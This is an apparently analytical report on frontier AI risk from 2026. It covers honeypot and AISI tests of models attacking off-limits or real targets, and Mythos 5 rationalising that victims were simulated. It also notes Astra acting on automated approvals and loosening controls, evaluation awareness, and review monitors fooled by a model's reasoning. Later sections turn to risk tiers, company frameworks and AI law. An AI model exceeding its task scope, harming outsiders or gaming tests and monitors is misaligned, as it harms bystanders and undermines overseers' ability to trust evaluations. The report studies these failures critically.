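A model that can manipulate its deployment context isn't necessarily likely to do so. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test to measure how often models attack an off-limits target. It used the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag as a decoy, or honeypot. Reaching the decoy took substantial effort, comparable to solving some of the easier ExploitGym problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits target in more than half of runs, while Astra attacked it in none. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs and otherwise failed without cheating.

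In 43% of sampled runs, Sol's reasoning included speculation about other agents and about contacting them. The figure for Astra was under 4%.

OpenAI says it did not build honeypots like these into Astra's training, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is some evidence that this training carried over to a new situation. However, both models reasoned unusually often about how the test worked. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot was built. Since Sol attacked in more than half of its runs, suspecting a trap doesn't seem to be enough to stop a model from attacking.

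### AISI's comparison of eight models

In AISI's simulations, the two OpenAI models had ranked in the opposite order, and its October follow-up extended the comparison to eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a hacking challenge with an assigned target and a record of failed attempts. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they looked in its reasoning for the main explanation.

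| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
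| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be too difficult. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 with the same tendencies might not match its clean record.

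Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. It might behave better on the real internet, but the attacks still went beyond its instructions. AISI's pre-release tests were also worrying. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%), and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

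The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of its PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios, though only after stating that the environment was simulated. A single rate can't describe a model's propensity if results vary this much between two tests of the same kind of behaviour.

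### Replaying the July incident

AISI ran its July exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had simply mistaken them for part of the exercise, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by going back to just before the model submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately,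 they asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" then stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs.

Five other models attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. This discrepancy nearly vanished for three of them when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, so the finding depends partly on the wording of the question.

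Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

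Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect. Anthropic investigated similar reasoning in its own incidents and found no single cause. The biased reasoning did not become more common during training, and adding more alignment exercises reduced it.

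### Instruction, ability and intention

Some of the evidence for manipulation comes from tests in which researchers tell a model to hide something or to fail on purpose. These tests show what the model can do on request, which matters for misuse and for deciding how far to trust a monitor. However, they provide very little evidence of what the model would do without such instructions.

In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI didn't ask its agents to break into Hugging Face, and AISI didn't ask Mythos 5 to invent people. But the models had been told to hack something, their usual filters were off, and their tasks were often close to impossible. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without leaving the intended scope. AISI adds that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions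 it needed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Two small counterexamples are the visa forms that an Anthropic model filed without permission and the coding tasks in which Astra loosened controls.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents as serious as the four it already knew about and found none. That is reassuring about severity, but it doesn't give a useful rate. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so in most transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to cause such an incident.

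A model that can manipulate its deployment context isn't necessarily inclined to do so, and a more capable model may well be better behaved, but it can still pose more risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned to date but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients go to more dangerous places because the guide is good.

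The same thing can happen when a model is given more tasks. OpenAI's simulation produced 73 serious flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra on the same tasks. If OpenAI gave Astra three times as many tasks because Astra was better at them, the company could expect about 102 serious flags.

A further objection is that researchers attribute intentions to models too readily. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a strong theory and attributed human traits to their animals, and that AI researchers risk making the same mistakes.

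Reading too much into a model's words can also lead people to excuse its behaviour. Anthropic did this in July, when it wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

The later studies partly answer the objection, because they used controlled comparisons as well as anecdotes. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This suggests that the history of the task biased the model's interpretation. "Motivated reasoning" may still be too human a label, but the argument depends only on a tendency to act in certain ways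 under certain conditions. The evidence of that tendency is strong for Mythos 5 in hacking exercises, but much weaker for ordinary work and for deliberate plans to mislead evaluators.

### How the frameworks respond

Google addresses this problem with a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from its own use of the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

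A member of GovAI, a research organisation, called this definition "notably vague" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and complained that Google doesn't make clear which tests would show whether a model meets it. The criticism is fair, although choosing the tests would be difficult. If a novice can't grow a virus with a model's help, that is evidence that the model's ability is limited. A test of stealth is harder to interpret, because a model that shows none may lack the ability or may be using it to hide what it can do.

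Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause serious harm. Developers learn about propensities mainly by watching how a model behaves, and evaluation awareness undermines this evidence most. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model states that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model may have recognised the test.

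Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments while also being good at deception. It says developers should then hold their analyses to "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but doesn't promise to do it unilaterally.

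The recommendation also applies only at the threshold for automated research, which may be too late. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no harm was real. Anthropic places even the later Mythos 5.1 well below the research threshold. It plans to have AI analyse the logs of all its critical development work, which makes the reliability of AI reviewers more important. The stricter standard would be more useful if it applied as soon as models began to produce or review evidence about their own safety.

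## Why a capability level is not a measure of risk

Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not show how much harm to expect from it. Risk here means expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up. For misuse, a simple version is:

expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success with the model's help × harm per success

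A capability level mainly concerns the third factor. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm and can access the model. Society's defences, such as vaccines and software updates, make success less likely or limit the damage.

The table compares two imaginary models. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cause harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
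| Share that safeguards block | 99% | None |
| Attempts in which the attacker gets help | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success with that help | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected successes | 0.1 | 2 |

Model A is five times as useful to an attacker as Model B, so it could easily be at a higher capability level. But Model B leads to 20 times as many successful attacks, because nothing stops people from using it.

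Model A stays less dangerous than Model B only while its safeguards block more than 80% of attempts. If a thief publishes its weights and people remove the safeguards, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 10. Persistence matters too, as it did with Astra's refusals. If each attacker tries up to 20 times, with an independent 1% chance of getting through each time, about 18% of them will get help, and the expected number of successes will be 1.8, almost as many as with Model B.

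A model's risk can therefore change while its capability level stays the same. Caputo and colleagues write that risk could rise if, for example, a skilled new group of attackers appeared or someone discovered a better way to jailbreak existing models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. OpenAI relied on this distinction between capability and risk when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards.

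The formula covers only misuse. For harm that a model causes on its own, the number of tasks people give it replaces the number of attempts, and its propensity to misbehave matters as well as its ability.

### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

Developers could sort models by expected harm instead of capability level. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work out how. In the resulting memo, published in June 2025, Caputo and 14 co-authors proposed a common standard for risk tiers.

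A developer would estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then place the system in a tier such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable". An 85% chance of a fairly trivial harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the trivial harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might be too high. Each tier would come with safeguards. If these couldn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not release the system.

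Caputo and colleagues argue that modelling harm shows how much danger a system poses, whereas a capability test shows only whether it has a harmful ability. Modelling also helps a developer choose safeguards, because it allows cost-benefit calculations that a capability level can't support. In one of their examples, which uses arbitrary numbers, a safeguard costs $500,000 and cuts the help attackers can get from a model by 10%. Applied to Model B, that would prevent about 0.2 successful attacks. If each successful attack did $100 million of damage, the safeguard would save $20 million, 40 times its cost.

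Common tiers would also let governments consider the risk from all companies' models together, since each developer assesses its own models but the public is exposed to all of them. Caputo and colleagues think public deliberation and government should determine how much risk is acceptable. Governments would also have to supply some of the information needed to estimate the risk, because an intelligence agency can judge better than an AI company how many groups want to build a weapon and how skilled they are.

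In their memo, Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates only where the evidence supports them. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because the field has established methods and a system for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard ones in well-defended systems, so small attacks would provide data before large ones happen.

They were right about the order, at least in tests. But OpenAI released Astra, which could break into the AI Security Institute's well-defended network, only five months after the institute first reported that a model had finished its easier exercise. That is very little time to collect and analyse data on real attacks.

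Loss of control is harder to model because the possible outcomes vary so much in severity. Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on representative scenarios where numbers would be too uncertain, and on capability where even scenarios can't be used. They also recommend safety buffers to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier, with larger buffers where the measurements are less certain or the risk is higher.

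### The case for capability thresholds

Developers can test capability before they know how people will use a model. They can give a partly trained model a virology test, but they can't measure how well its filters work until they have built them. Caputo and colleagues propose assigning a preliminary tier even before training, based on the planned computing power, data and design. That tier would mostly be a forecast of the model's capabilities.

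The uncertainty in harm estimates is a bigger problem. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that some estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", and multiplying uncertain numbers makes this worse. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is two successful attacks, but the analyst knows the number of attempts, the share that get past the safeguards and the chance of success only to within a factor of ten either way. If the three errors are independent, they typically combine to a factor of about 54:

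10<sup>√3</sup> ≈ 54

The true figure could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 108, so a system with that estimate might belong in almost any tier. Uncertain inputs also give a developer that wants to release a model more room to choose optimistic values. An outsider can rerun a benchmark, but can't easily check a company's guess about how many terrorists will sign up to use a model.

Capability tests are also uncertain, as the ambiguous results in biology showed. Caputo and colleagues add that tests may miss a dangerous skill in a model with uneven abilities, and that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Still, the developer only has to estimate one uncertain quantity instead of several.

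Even a very rough harm model can help developers choose safeguards, because some of the uncertainty cancels out when they compare options. A filter that lets half as many attempts through halves the expected harm from misuse, whether there are ten attackers or 10,000. Developers can therefore reasonably use capability thresholds to decide when to act, and harm models to decide which safeguards to add. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they need to estimate how much harm to expect, and for the worst threats that estimate is still very weak.

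AI developers have moved partly towards using risk tiers. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework pairs these tiers with a procedure for deciding which risks to accept.

### Marginal risk

A developer may also consider its model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what other available models already pose. If attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model, blocking them may achieve very little. Google applies this reasoning to misuse, writing that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

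That may be true of each company, but the result is poor if they all act on it. Suppose ten companies each offer an unprotected model as capable as Model B. If one adds filters, attackers can switch to the other nine, so the expected number of successes stays at 2. If all ten add filters that block 99% of attempts, and attackers don't try more often, the expected number falls to 0.02.

Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose developers release ten unprotected models one after another, and each makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the last. Starting from Model B, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 5.2 over the ten releases.

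OpenAI partly guards against this by using a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, when it decides whether a model is High in biology and chemistry. But the baseline for the next step changes with what competitors do. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds.

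Anthropic allows itself to argue that a model adds little to existing risk, but requires itself to disclose more when it does. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of going ahead. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. These disclosures make it harder for a company to present a small addition to a large risk as safe, though they don't reduce the total risk.

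### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for classification by capability level. They trail the best closed models by months, and their developers can't enforce most safeguards after release. A user can train away the refusals, leave out the filters and run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer can't withdraw the copies if it later discovers a danger.

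Capability is a better guide to risk for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because close to 100% of misuse attempts get past the safeguards. Expected harm then depends mainly on how capable the model is, how many people try to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer does.

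Developers also have to test a model differently if they intend to release its weights. OpenAI's framework recommends fine-tuning such a model (training it further) as part of capability tests, because an attacker could do the same. It also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. When someone finds one after release, the developer can add safeguards to a closed model but can only warn people about an open one.

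Open models soon match closed ones, which limits how much harm a closed developer's safeguards can prevent. Suppose Model A faces 1,000 attempts spread evenly over a year, but attackers switch to an equally capable open-weight model when it appears after six months. The expected number of successes is 0.05 in the first half of the year and 5 in the second. Without any safeguards on Model A, the total for the year would have been 10, so the safeguards prevent about half the harm but have almost no effect after attackers switch.

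Defenders can still use those six months to reduce the risk. If software makers fix enough flaws to cut an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of successful attacks in the second half falls from 5 to 1. This is a reason to give vetted defenders early access to a strong cyber model. The extra time helps less against biological weapons, because developing a new vaccine or better outbreak detection usually takes much longer than updating software.

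The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on what its developer compares it with. If closed models have had the same ability for months but have good safeguards, the open release gives attackers an ability they could not readily use before. The first open-weight model past a threshold may therefore add a great deal of risk, while the second adds much less, even though both have reached the same capability level.

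### What a level commits a developer to

Assigning a capability level to a system can reduce risk only if the developer acts on it. All three companies make at least some of their actions depend on what competitors do, for similar reasons. Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. OpenAI notes that its own safeguards could reduce risk less if a competitor releases a system without protections.

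OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor are weakest when they matter most, which is when the competitor releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. Almost any filter would then meet the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI could also argue that weakening its own filters adds little to the overall risk, because attackers can already use the other model. That would leave the requirement to announce the change publicly as the main restraint.

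Anthropic's change in February 2026 drew more attention because its earlier policies had implied that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptably low. But Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that those policies always had an exception in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in 2024, let the exception apply when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

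Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

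Anthropic fears that a developer that pauses alone will let careless competitors take the lead and lose its own ability to do safety research. The company now makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
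| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, with delays if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

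Neither promise to delay applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the change, although it said it had not yet arisen. The promises also require evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

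Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also welcomed its new risk reports, which cover some models that only its staff can use.

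Williams and Freund still had serious concerns. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway would have less effect. Other companies might copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. They also argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

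I agree that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it expects to break. But Anthropic had benefited from the stronger promise for more than two years. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. A policy of voluntary promises depends on people believing them, so this loss of trust does harm even if the new policy is more accurate.

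The dispute widened in November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a "rare coalition". They include Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and physicist Max Tegmark, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

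*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit cited the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. That part of the accusation is well founded. The word "quietly" is a less fair description of the February change, since Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons, and Kaplan discussed them with a national magazine. The number and variety of signatories show how widely people distrust the company, but not that it is less safe than its competitors. Two of those competitors also take other companies' safeguards into account.

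According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, CNN, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, Axios, 2026) described a delay in training. These measures differ because a pause in release protects the public from misuse, but a company can still face danger from a model it trains and uses internally.

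The announcement shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding promise, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors therefore did not seem to expect the pause to be very costly, but one day's trading is weak evidence.

Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland believes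 that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a national rule binding every American developer would have the same problem as Anthropic's old promise, because developers in other countries could continue.

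## Capability levels in law

A government can bind every developer on its territory, which no company can do. But lawmakers have mostly avoided defining dangerous capabilities. Instead, they decide which companies have duties using criteria such as a system's purpose, the amount of computation used to train it and its developer's revenue. They then leave those companies to define the capability levels.

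### The EU's two schemes

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in two ways, the first of which is by use. The law firm Kennedys describes rules ranging from prohibitions, through strict requirements for high-risk systems, to transparency duties for lower-risk ones. A system's capability matters very little in this first classification.

The second scheme covers general-purpose models and has a stricter class for those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took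 more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

*Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Because this definition compares a model with other models, a model could stop meeting it as others improve, without becoming any less dangerous. Whether a model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold doesn't depend on what other models can do.

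A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. It can also designate a model that the developer never reported (EY, 2025). The criteria for designation begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation, which are again indirect measures of capability (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13*).

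The Commission therefore has some power to assign a level, but the Act sets only one threshold. The Act also applies only to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This is a weakness if some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

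The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives them a detailed way to do so. Following the Code is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework, in which it:

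- defines its systemic risk tiers and explains why it chose them;
- outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached;
- explains whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to proceed.

Before releasing a model, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

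CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance, so despite their name they are closer to capability levels than to tiers of expected harm. For example, in an early template for these frameworks, the evaluator METR puts a model in the "unacceptable" tier for cyber offence if it can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own.

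Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, setting the criteria in advance stops a company from changing its tolerance to suit a release. This protection is limited because a company may confirm its first framework as late as two weeks before its model goes on the market, and may revise it later if it records what it changed and why. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of each version within five business days of confirming it, so the office can at least compare them.

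The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the company can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply with the Act by 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### California and New York

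California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026.

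The amended New York law copies much of California's. The table compares the full texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Trains such a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same |
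| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new model | Same |
| What it sends to the state | Summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same |
| Registration | None | Required to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state; renewed every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after there is reason to believe one has occurred |
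| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but don't need a safety framework.

Neither state defines a capability level. Each requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer with a single threshold can also comply.

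The states define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's standard for severe harm is much higher, so its thresholds could miss an attack that kills 60 people, which the states would count as a catastrophe.

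When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 had been in force for eight months. The law required OpenAI to publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it could do in a system card. The Critical rating triggered no additional duty in California. The Hugging Face break-in probably did not count as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the rest covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

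### Holding companies to their own frameworks

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, because a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. It can also be fined for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might matter more than the fine.

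A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to stopping work on a dangerous model and another commits only to reviewing it. If both continue the work, only the first has broken its framework. A developer can legally weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The legal force of an AI developer's safety promise may depend on which document contains it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals with SB 53 and the EU Code. When OpenAI announced it, the company wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law's requirements. If OpenAI failed to follow one of those practices, a court might have to decide whether SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework too. It could well, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents,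 as written protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

The EU Code may also explain why the Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. Manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks.

### Stronger proposals in the states

Both states considered stricter rules before settling on disclosure. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed that rule, so New York no longer needs to judge whether a model's risk is reasonable.

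Some New York lawmakers want the state to oversee AI companies more closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (May 2026) would have a state office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a broader proposal from November that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit companies' computing power.

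Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer has complied. The audits begin in January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could find that a company followed its framework even if the framework's thresholds are in the wrong place.

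DWT considers the three states' laws a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. That may not last, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

### China's rules for public services

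In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the country's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 instead uses a service's potential to influence public opinion or mobilise people as its trigger. Providers of such services must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures also make providers responsible for illegal content, including content that threatens the state.

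The measures don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A weak chatbot with a large audience could therefore need an assessment under these measures, while a model kept inside a laboratory would not, even if it was excellent at hacking. The measures also call for "classified and graded" supervision but don't define grades by what a model can do.

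### Computation as a trigger

Training computation has practical advantages as a legal threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation does well on all three. A developer can estimate it from the planned hardware and training time, whereas a capability test requires a trained model and, for biology, perhaps months of laboratory work.

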